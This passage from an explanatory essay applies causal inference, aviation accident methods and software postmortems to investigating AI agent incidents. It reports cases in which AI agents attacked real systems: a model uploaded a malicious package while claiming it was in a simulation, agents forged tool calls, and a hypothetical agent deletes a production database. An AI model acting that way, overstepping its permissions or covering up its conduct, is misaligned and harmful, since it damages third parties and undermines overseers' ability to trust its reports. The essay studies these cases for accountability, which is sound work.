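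Both patterns give 60 deletions under the old name and 30 under the clearer one, so no edit experiment could tell them apart. But in pattern A, half of the 60 deletions would have happened under the clearer name too, while in pattern B the clearer name would have prevented all 60 and caused 30 others.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies them to language models. Association means only observing a pattern, for example that agents more often delete databases with unclear names. Intervention means changing the name and seeing what happens in new runs. Counterfactual reasoning is about how a past event would have gone if something had been different. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and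 Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where establishing fault requires showing that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the lapse in care. An edit experiment is an intervention, but the customer is asking about a counterfactual.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how far experiments can narrow down the answer. They use the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that the act would not have happened without a given factor, given that both occurred. If experimenters set the factor themselves, and the act occurs at rate p1 with it and p0 without it, then

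max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1).

The limits depend on how many runs could end in a deletion under both names. With p1 = 0.6 and p0 = 0.3, at most 30 runs in 100 could, because only 30 end in a deletion under the clearer name. At least 30 of the 60 original deletions therefore needed the old name, so the lower limit is 0.5. There may also be no runs that end in a deletion under both names, in which case all 60 needed the old name and the upper limit is 1. Every value in between fits the rates equally well.

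PN is exactly 0.5 only if the clearer name never provokes a deletion that the old name would not have. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity. If the clearer name does provoke such deletions, in a share q of all runs, then

PN = (p1 − p0 + q)/p1.

With q at 10%, for example, PN is 67%.

A clearer name could lead to a deletion because an agent might take "db-production" as a sign that it had found the system the clean-up instruction was about. It could also happen by chance, because a new name slightly changes the probabilities of later tokens. With the same random draws, an agent that would have stopped to ask permission might instead delete the database.

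The lower limit on PN is above 0.5 whenever the factor more than doubles the rate of the act. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for legal responsibility. They consider it a conservative version of the "more probable than not" standard, because PN can be above 0.5 even when the rate less than doubles. The old name exactly doubles the rate of deletion, so a court applying the criterion strictly would reject the customer's claim, even though PN is at least 0.5.

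This calculation treats the measured rates as exact. With 40 runs of each version, a 95% interval for the lower limit is about 14% to 71%. The formula also holds only if nothing else that affects deletions varies with the name. The company's experiment met this condition, but a comparison of past incidents might not, because databases with unclear names may also be older and less well protected.

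For the clean-up instruction, p1 is 0.6 and p0 is 0.05, so PN is between 92% and 100%. This range assumes that the agent read such an instruction, which the company considered only 37.5% likely. The probability that the agent read one and that the deletion would not have happened without it is therefore between 34% and 37.5%. The range for the name depends on a similar assumption, because every run in that experiment included an instruction.

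The company could narrow the range for the name by using more detail about the runs. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives tighter limits from measurements of other variables. Suppose half of the company's versions contain a blunt instruction and half a mild one, with these invented results:

| Instruction | Deletions under the old name | Deletions under the clearer name | PN for the old name |
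|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 90% | 55% | 39% to 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 5% | 83% to 100% |

The average rates are still 60% and 30%, but three quarters of the deletions under the old name followed a blunt instruction. With deletion rates as high as 90% and 55%, many runs must end in a deletion under both names. The combined range for PN is now 50% to 62.5%. If the company found the actual file, it could use just one row, and the answer would depend heavily on which row.

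### Recovering the random draw

If the investigator knew which random numbers the software had used, they could rerun the agent with the same numbers and the clearer name to see whether it still deleted the database. The numbers are usually lost, but the recorded tokens contain some information about them. Oberst and Sontag show how to use such information to study medical decisions, and Ravfogel and colleagues do the same for language models.

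The method assumes that the software draws tokens by adding random noise to their scores, as in the DiFR tests:

chosen token = the i with the largest z(i)/T + g(i), where g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)).

Here z(i) and T are again the token's score and the temperature, and each u(i) is a separate random number between 0 and 1. The values g(i) are called Gumbel noise, and with them each token wins exactly as often as the standard sampling rule requires. The investigator then proceeds as follows:

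1. Recompute the scores for the original text.
2. For each recorded token, draw a set of noise values and discard it if a different token would have won. Repeat until a set fits.
3. Make the edit and generate the text again with the same noise.
4. Repeat the whole procedure many times and count how often the deletion disappears.

The resulting share is an estimate of PN. It can differ a lot from the result of an ordinary edit experiment, which uses fresh noise. Suppose a token had a probability of 2% and the edit lowers this to 1%, leaving the relative odds of the other tokens unchanged. The model then picks that token 1% of the time with fresh noise, but half the time with noise that fits the original choice, because that noise must have raised the token's score a lot relative to the others.

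Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT2-XL that they had altered to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris, inferred the noise, and used it to regenerate the sentences with the altered model. About 55% of the new sentences named Rome. Unrelated details also changed; in one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became Pope Hadrian.

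In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) avoid having to infer the noise by saving the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little storage. Restarting from the original seed isn't enough, because the new run begins partway through the text and the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens. In one test, Llama 3 wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest with the same noise. The new story began the same way but ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love.

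Changing the name changed the ending, even though the name had no obvious bearing on the plot. Renaming the database could also prevent a deletion by accident, even if the agent had never been confused about the server. The old name would then count as necessary under PN in that run, although its meaning would not explain the deletion.

### Why the sampler matters

Software can draw tokens with the right probabilities in many ways, and the answer to a counterfactual question depends on which way it used. Suppose the agent has a single choice between deleting the database and keeping it, and the software draws one random number u between 0 and 1. It could assign part of the range to each option in either of these ways:

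| Order of the options | Deletes under the old name if | Deletes under the clearer name if | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion always comes first | u is below 0.6 | u is below 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The likelier option comes first | u is below 0.6 | u is 0.7 or more | 1 |

Both samplers have the same two deletion rates, 60% and 30%, so no one can tell from the transcript or any number of replays which one the software used. But their PN values are at opposite ends of Tian and Pearl's range.

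Oberst and Sontag construct a similar example with four outcomes. They favour the Gumbel model because it has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that an edit can change the outcome only if some alternative has become more likely relative to the original one. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the software drew A, and an edit raises A's probability to 0.7, the same noise must produce A again. Stability seems sensible, but it is a view about how counterfactuals ought to behave, and the incident provides no evidence for it. Chatzi and colleagues also cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

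For a single choice between deleting and keeping, the Gumbel model gives a PN of exactly 0.5. The clearer name makes deletion less likely relative to keeping, so stability implies that it never turns "keep" into "delete", which is the monotonicity assumption again. The Gumbel noise adds nothing to that assumption here. For a long command or a page of reasoning, PN can be higher than 0.5, because one changed token early on can lead to a deletion that would not otherwise have happened.

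A provider that still has its sampling code could check how the software draws tokens. If it had also saved the random number generator's state, it could rerun the edited context with the original random numbers. This would show what the software would have produced, but the result might depend on the order in which the code lists the tokens. That order seems a poor basis for deciding whether the database's name caused the agent's action.

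The company in the example has a more basic problem because it lacks both the lost steps and the agent's reasoning. It would have to write replacements and infer noise for text that the agent may never have read or written. Oberst and Sontag show what can go wrong when a model leaves something out. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and built a model that ignored blood sugar and diabetes. About 10% of the patients died under the treatment they received but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under a new treatment policy. The researchers examined one of these cases and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

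### When either of two causes was enough

Now suppose the agent had two separate reasons to delete the database. It had read a clean-up instruction, and it had worked out that a deletion would make the tests pass. Suppose also that replays end in a deletion 95% of the time with both reasons present, 90% with either one alone, and 5% with neither. PN is then only 5% to 11% for each reason, but at least 95% for the two together. A company that removed one reason at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

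Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) proposes a definition of "actual cause" that deals with such cases. Roughly, a factor is an actual cause of an event if both occurred and the event depends on the factor when certain other circumstances are held fixed, possibly at values they didn't actually have. If the shortcut hadn't existed, the deletion would have depended on the instruction, so the instruction is a cause. By the same reasoning, the shortcut is also a cause. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows other circumstances to be held fixed only at their actual values. Under that version, the instruction and the shortcut together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

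Both versions can also handle a backup cause. Suppose the agent deleted the database at step 31 because of the instruction, but would otherwise have deleted it at step 35 to get the tests to pass. The company would have lost the database either way, so the instruction wasn't necessary for the loss. But the agent did not in fact delete anything at step 35, and if we hold that fact fixed, the loss depends on the instruction. The instruction is therefore an actual cause of the loss. The company should specify whether it is explaining the command at step 31 or the loss of the database, because the instruction was necessary for the command but not for the loss.

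Verdicts like these depend on which factors the investigator puts in the causal model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that this makes judgements of actual causation subjective. For example, if the company considered only the name, the instruction and the shortcut, it would never identify the lack of a filter for destructive commands as a cause, even if such a filter would have stopped the deletion.

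### How much evidence the past leaves behind

Better evidence might still turn up, and philosophers of science disagree about how much of it to expect. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, is optimistic, arguing that most events leave many scattered effects and that a small selection of them is usually enough to work out what happened. A few pieces of glass show that a window broke, and a criminal who wants to hide a crime has to remove every footprint and fingerprint separately. Historical scientists therefore look for a "smoking gun", a trace that clearly favours one available explanation over the others. The asteroid that struck the Earth 65 million years ago left shocked quartz, glass droplets, soot and the metal iridium, and Cleland argues that the case for an impact would still be excellent without the iridium.

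Sober and Steel (2013) are more cautious in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, because some processes destroy information about their past. If several past states lead to the same present state, even perfect knowledge of the present can't show which of them occurred. In a causal chain where each stage depends only on the one before, the last stage can't contain more information about the first than any stage between them does. How much information survives depends on the process. When every animal in a population has a trait, this reveals less about the earlier population if natural selection steadily favoured the trait than if it spread by chance, because selection would have led to the same result from many starting points.

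Sober and Steel's account fits the computation behind a command better than Cleland's does. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while the state at one layer may consist of thousands of numbers. Many different states therefore lead to the same command, and the server soon discards the one that occurred.

However, an investigator can sometimes recover a computation from its causes instead of its effects. If the exact text and the model's weights survive, rerunning the model on that text reproduces nearly the same internal states, and the main thing missing is the random draw. Nobody can do this for the extinction of the dinosaurs, and the company cannot do it for the deletion because it has lost most of the text.

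Cleland's optimism is more reasonable for events outside the model, where a copy of the file from step 12 may survive. Suppose the file told agents to delete old databases with an unusual option that skips the final backup, and the recorded deletion command includes that option. If the option appears in 80% of deletions by agents following the file and in 1% of other deletions, its presence favours the file as the cause by a factor of 80, which makes it close to a smoking gun.

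Sober and Steel mention a convention that treats a factor of 8 or more as strong evidence. By that standard, the deletion alone, with its factor of 12, was strong evidence of an instruction, even though the probability of an instruction remained below 50%.

Some mental states probably leave more evidence than others. Sober and Steel point out that an ancient ancestor with many living descendants can be easier to study than a recent one with few. Similarly, if the agent believed from step 20 that it was on staging, that belief could have affected what it wrote at every later step, and the company has all of that text. A consideration that came up only in the missing reasoning at step 31 may have left no trace except the command.

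## How aviation investigators explain a crew's decisions

Air accident investigators have much the same problem as the company in the database example. No instrument records what a pilot is thinking, and the pilots often die in the crash. Investigators still explain what crews decided and why, under rules about who holds the evidence and how firmly to state a conclusion.

### The rules of an investigation

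Most of these rules come from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of standards that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, first adopted in 1951. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Court proceedings that do apportion blame or liability should be separate. Investigators normally can't release witness statements or cockpit recordings for other uses, partly because people would say less if they expected a prosecutor to read their words.

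The country where the accident happened usually leads the investigation. It has to keep the wreckage and recorders in safe custody, and its investigators have unrestricted control over them. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's country, can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. These countries can also comment on the draft report, and if the lead investigators reject a comment, the country that made it can have the comment printed as an appendix. A manufacturer can therefore supply expertise and argue its case, but it can't remove a finding from the report.

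Large airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores speech, radio calls and background noise. Both must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. Older voice recorders kept only the last 30 minutes, but ICAO now requires 25 hours on new large aircraft.

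Some agencies also grade their findings. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (Walker and Bills, 2008) describes how the Australian Transport Safety Bureau does this. The bureau calls something a contributing factor if the accident would probably not have happened without it, which is close to asking for the probability of necessity. It uses the term only when it puts the likelihood above 66%, and lists less certain or less relevant matters under other headings. By this standard, the company couldn't call the clean-up instruction a contributing factor, because the probability that the agent read one and would not have acted without it was at most 37.5%. The company could still report the instruction as a possibility worth guarding against.

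### Arguing from what the crew did and could see

Investigators combine several kinds of evidence to explain a decision. The voice recorder may show which options the pilots discussed, and the data recorder shows what they did with the controls and when. Training records and manuals show what the pilots had practised and which procedures they were supposed to follow. Investigators can use the recorded data to work out which warnings and instrument readings the crew had in front of them at each moment. They also look at the crew's sleep and activities over the previous few days, and interview the pilots if they survived.

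The main danger is hindsight. Fischhoff (1975) had people read the same description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four outcomes. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who had been told that the British won put it at about 57%. An investigator always knows the outcome, so the signs that pointed to it look more obvious than they were at the time.

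In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, urges investigators to ask why the crew's actions made sense to them at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention was, instead of asking what they should have noticed. This means going through the timeline and listing, for each moment, only what the crew could have seen or heard by then and what else they were busy with.

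The method carries over quite well to agents. Suppose again that a tool result at step 27 labelled the server as production. The label looks like a warning to someone who knows that the agent deleted the database four steps later, but in the agent's context it may have been one word in several hundred lines of test output. If the exact context survives, an investigator knows more about what was available to the agent than a crash investigator knows about a pilot. A cockpit has many displays, and the recorders don't show which one the pilot was looking at.

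But Dekker's question assumes that the act made sense to somebody. That assumption is reasonable for professionals who don't want to die, but less safe for a language model, whose action may have depended on a random draw early in its reasoning. Investigators also take a risk when they adopt the point of view of the person or agent under investigation, as the analysis agents did in the Hugging Face case. Aviation investigators have some protection because they can check what the crew said against the data recorder.

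### When the recorders stopped

SilkAir Flight 185, a Boeing 737, was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Jakarta to Singapore on 19 December 1997 when it went into a steep dive. It crashed into the Musi River in Sumatra, killing all 104 people aboard. The voice recorder had stopped several minutes before the dive began, and the data recorder had stopped shortly before it. The crew made no distress call.

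Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee led the investigation. Its final report (2000) concluded that the technical investigation had found no evidence that explained the accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which represented the country that built the aircraft, disagreed in its comments on the draft. It argued that:

- the path of the dive was consistent with someone holding the nose down by hand;
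- someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose;
- the crew could have recovered from the dive but didn't try;
- the captain was more likely than the first officer to have made the control inputs.

The two agencies had the same wreckage, radar data and recordings. The NTSB had no direct evidence of intent, so it argued largely by elimination. It found no mechanical failure that could account for the dive, while a deliberate act would explain both the dive and why the voice recorder had stopped. Earlier that year, the captain had disconnected a voice recorder to preserve a conversation with a co-pilot. This made it somewhat more likely that he had done so again, but his earlier reason was unrelated to crashing an aircraft.

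The strength of an argument by elimination depends on its list of alternatives. In 2004, a Los Angeles jury blamed a faulty valve in the rudder controls and ordered the manufacturer to pay three families more than $43 million. The NTSB had found no mechanical cause, but juries don't have to follow its conclusions, and US law bars its reports from damages suits.

The NTSB's explanation seems more likely, because the alternative requires two recorders and an aircraft to have failed within minutes of each other for unrelated or undiscovered reasons. The Indonesian committee's refusal to name a cause is also defensible if the committee required a higher standard of proof. The disagreement is easier to judge because Annex 13 let both agencies publish their reasoning.

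If the agent's logging in the database example had stopped before the deletion, the company would face a similar choice. It would need to know whether the agent could have turned the logging off, whether the logs also fail by accident, and how often agents turn off logging in harmless runs. An agent might, for example, do so because a full disk was making the tests fail.

### Flying the decision again

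On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people aboard survived.

Investigators had plenty of evidence of how the captain reached his decision. Within a minute of the bird strike, a controller offered him a runway at LaGuardia, and he replied that he couldn't take it and might end up in the Hudson. He then asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, before saying "We can't do it." He later told investigators that he had judged both airports to be out of reach. The recording matters because he made those remarks before anyone knew that landing on the river would work.

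Whether he was right is a separate question, and the NTSB investigated it by having pilots fly the situation again in an Airbus simulator. Its report (2010) describes 20 attempts to reach a runway from a point just before the loss of thrust. The investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. The other 15 went as follows:

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
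| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

These pilots succeeded in 53% of attempts, but they knew what was about to happen and turned towards an airport at once. The real crew first had to recognise what had happened and consider the options. When a pilot waited 35 seconds before turning towards runway 13, the attempt failed. The 53% success rate therefore does not show that the captain should have turned back, and the NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

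There were too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. The true rate for an immediate turn could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The NTSB report describes only one attempt with the delay, and by the formula for a count of zero, a single failure can't rule out a success rate as high as 95%. The conclusion is still sound because it doesn't depend only on the count. A gliding aircraft without enough height to reach a runway will fall short every time, and this one would have come down in a crowded city.

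The delay also guarded against hindsight. Without it, the NTSB would have compared the captain with pilots who already knew the answer. Someone who replays an agent can make the same mistake by adding a clarification that the original agent never had, or by branching after the agent had worked out which server it was on.

### A machine that logged its classifications

A road accident comes closer to the agent case, because the decision under investigation was partly a computer's. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car's software had logged how it classified her at each moment, as the NTSB's report (2019) describes:

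| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle |
| 5.2 | An unknown object |
| 4.2 | A vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes an unknown object |
| 2.6 | A bicycle |
| 1.5 | An unknown object |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, now in the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in good time, but whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Each time, it had to predict her path without that history, and it often treated her as stationary or as moving along her own lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing. When it finally detected the danger, it waited one second before responding, because Uber had added a delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking.

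The NTSB could explain the car's behaviour in this much detail because programmers had defined the labels in the log and the code specified what followed from each one. An agent's internal states have no such labels, and no line of code specifies what the model does with them. The agent's harness would be a closer equivalent to the car's software, because its filters and permission checks are ordinary software and it can log their decisions.

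Even this log explained only part of the crash. The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been distracted by her phone, and a camera inside the car had shown her repeatedly looking down. The board also listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and inadequate risk assessment as contributing factors. A complete record of the car's classifications couldn't have shown why Uber had relied on one person to stay alert while the car drove itself.

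### Running an agent where a pilot can't be rerun

The pilots in the Airbus simulator were substitutes for the captain, but an investigator who has the model can rerun the agent itself, as many times as the budget allows, and can change what it reads. Anthropic did this in 2026 after Claude models broke into real systems during four hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

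In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this as the likely explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

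Anthropic changed its view partly because of reruns, in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often, but attacked about as often as before. It refrained from attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. This counts against the idea that it attacked because it believed the systems were simulated.

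In another experiment, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to read the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic takes this as evidence of biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted what it saw in whatever way allowed it to continue. Dekker would probably point out that the original agent saw these results after being told it had no internet access and working for many hours on that assumption, while the copies had neither the instruction nor the history. Some of the difference may therefore be an ordinary effect of context.

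The reruns also cast doubt on an act that had looked good. An internal research model had stopped its attack immediately after realising that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, a test that crash investigators can't run on a pilot, the model continued attacking in most runs, so its restraint may have been luck.

Reruns have the same limitation as flight simulators, because the subject may know the situation isn't real. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario and tested two newer models in it. They took harmful actions less often, but still often enough to worry the company. In every case they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world.

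### What investigators know about people and about models

The NTSB could reject the immediate turn as unrealistic because researchers have studied for decades how long people take to recognise an emergency and act. Research on fatigue, distraction and how poorly people monitor machines that rarely fail also helped explain the operator's behaviour in Tempe. People differ, but the next generation of pilots will react about as quickly as this one.

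What is known about one model may not apply to the next release. In Anthropic's replication of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It searched its training for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find one.

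A finding from the 1980s about human attention can still help to explain a crash today. Investigators of AI agents, however, have to start again with each new model, and they have little general theory for predicting which measurements will matter. This partly offsets the advantage of being able to rerun the agent.

### Who keeps the record

Flight recorders aren't tamper-proof. If the NTSB was right about the SilkAir crash, a pilot stopped a recorder by cutting its power. But a crew can't normally rewrite what a recorder has already stored, and investigators take the recorder away after an accident.

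Agent logs lack both protections. The company under scrutiny usually keeps them in a format it chooses, and the agent may be able to access them, as the forged tool calls in the Hugging Face case show. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (October 2026), METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe their agents as security-critical infrastructure.

A developer can also miss evidence in good faith. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that had internet access. The company noticed them only in August, while assembling material METR had requested for an outside investigation that had not yet begun, and found the fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, which turned up nothing else as severe.

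European law will require some record-keeping. Four articles of the EU's AI Act matter most here, and they cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or critical infrastructure:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
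- **Article 26** puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system, which must also report serious incidents.
- **Article 73** requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days, and to investigate it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 73 also contains the Act's nearest equivalent to the custody of wreckage. The provider must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This is much weaker than Annex 13, because the provider keeps the system and, once it has told the authorities, this rule no longer prevents the change. The rule also doesn't expressly require the provider to preserve an unaltered copy of the model.

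Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. Most coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act, so the company in the database example might have no duty to keep anything. Even where Article 12 applies, a log of "events" need not include the full context or the agent's reasoning.

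### Letting outsiders in

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that developers log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would ask what "motives" drove the behaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

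To answer such questions, the researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to provide basic facts sooner.

The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues could answer only seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI had defined. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry that starts after the wreckage has been destroyed. The comparison is a little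 harsh, since OpenAI says it encrypted the main model rather than deleting it, but the researchers still couldn't run it.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had agreed to broader terms for its own four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

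METR's list of updates showed no report from this investigation in late November 2026, but the list also omits the Hugging Face report, so this is only weak evidence that none was published. METR did publish a report that month on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that project is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

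The November report revived an argument about who controls what outsiders may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it lists the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

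Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

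That argument is stronger for a report on research methods than for one on an incident. An explanation of why an agent attacked a company seldom requires details of how the developer speeds up training, although it may require some facts about how the model was trained. Developers also don't always use their powers to veto or redact a report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

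A right that nobody uses can still affect what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about this because an airline can't decline to have its crash investigated.

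Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body with similar powers for AI. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They would limit it to serious incidents that meet clear triggers, and would protect some confidential information by statute. TechSpot reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI in September about the restrictions on independent investigators.

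Confidentiality isn't a decisive objection to such a body. The NTSB also handles trade secrets and relies on manufacturers for technical help, but manufacturers don't decide what it may publish. An AI investigator would also need a working copy of the system that made the decision and enough computing power to run it thousands of times, which the NTSB has never had to ask for.

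## How software postmortems explain failures

Most companies whose agents cause damage won't have an accident agency to investigate it, so they will probably investigate it themselves and write a postmortem, as software companies already do after an outage. When AI developers publish a postmortem, it is often the most detailed account that outsiders can read.

### What goes into a postmortem

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) did a lot to spread the practice. A Google-style postmortem gives a timeline, the impact on users, the causes, and corrective actions, each with a named owner. Teams decide in advance which incidents need one, such as any loss of data, and colleagues review the draft.

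The book's sample postmortem describes a 66-minute outage of an invented search service for Shakespeare's works. The outage follows the discovery of a new sonnet containing a word that appears nowhere else in Shakespeare. Every search for a word the service doesn't have fails and uses up a little of the server's resources, which nobody had noticed because such searches were rare. News of the sonnet then brings many of them. The outage required both the resource leak and the extra traffic, and the template has room for both, along with a section on where the team got lucky.

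Like air accident reports, Google's postmortems don't blame individuals. The writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. This works well for engineers because it directs attention to tools and procedures. But a company that assumes the same about its agent rules out some possible explanations before it investigates. In the database example, one of these is that the agent knew the company would object and went ahead anyway.

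### One root cause or many

A popular way to find causes is the "five whys", a method from Toyota that involves asking why a failure happened, then asking why again of each answer. Taiichi Ohno, who developed the company's production system, gave the example of a machine that stopped because a fuse blew. The fuse blew because a bearing was short of oil, and the bearing was short of oil because the oil pump was drawing too little. The pump was drawing too little because its shaft was worn, and the shaft was worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scraps. Someone who stopped at the first answer would replace the fuse and soon have to replace it again.

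The company in the database example might ask:

1. Why did customers lose their data? The agent deleted the production database.
2. Why could it do that? The staging password also worked on production.
3. Why? An engineer copied the production settings to create the staging server.
4. Why? The company had no procedure for issuing separate passwords.
5. Why not? Nobody was responsible for the staging server.

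These invented answers lead to a sensible fix. But the second question was about why the agent *could* delete the database. A colleague who asked why it *did* would follow a different chain of questions, leading to the lost part of the transcript. Both chains could end at a correct "root cause".

Richard Cook, a doctor and safety researcher, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that a serious accident takes several faults, none of which would have been enough alone, so choosing one as the root cause is a mistake. In *The Infinite Hows* (2014), John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, argued for asking how something happened instead of why, because "how" gets people to describe the conditions they faced, while "why" tends to produce a single answer and often a culprit.

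Cook and Allspaw are right about explanation, but the five whys can still lead to a good repair. If an accident needed four faults, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so a team can choose the easiest one to fix without explaining the others. However, the other three faults remain and may combine with something new to cause another accident.

Like Dekker, Allspaw objects to statements such as "they should have checked the server's name". These statements describe something that didn't happen and don't explain why nobody checked.

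The same objection doesn't apply to edit experiments, even though they are also about what didn't happen, because the company can run them and find out if it was wrong. When it renamed the database, deletions fell from 60% to 30%, but the experiment could have shown no drop. The edit also changes the conditions the agent faced, which Allspaw wants investigators to study.

However, some edits just turn a "should have" statement into an instruction. Suppose the company adds "Before you delete anything, make sure the server isn't production", and deletions fall to 2%. A confused agent would now check and discover its mistake. An agent following a clean-up instruction would now have a newer instruction that conflicted with it, and one that had knowingly gone ahead would now face an explicit prohibition. All three explanations predict the drop, so the company learns very little about the cause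 from testing this remedy.

### The stolen Microsoft key

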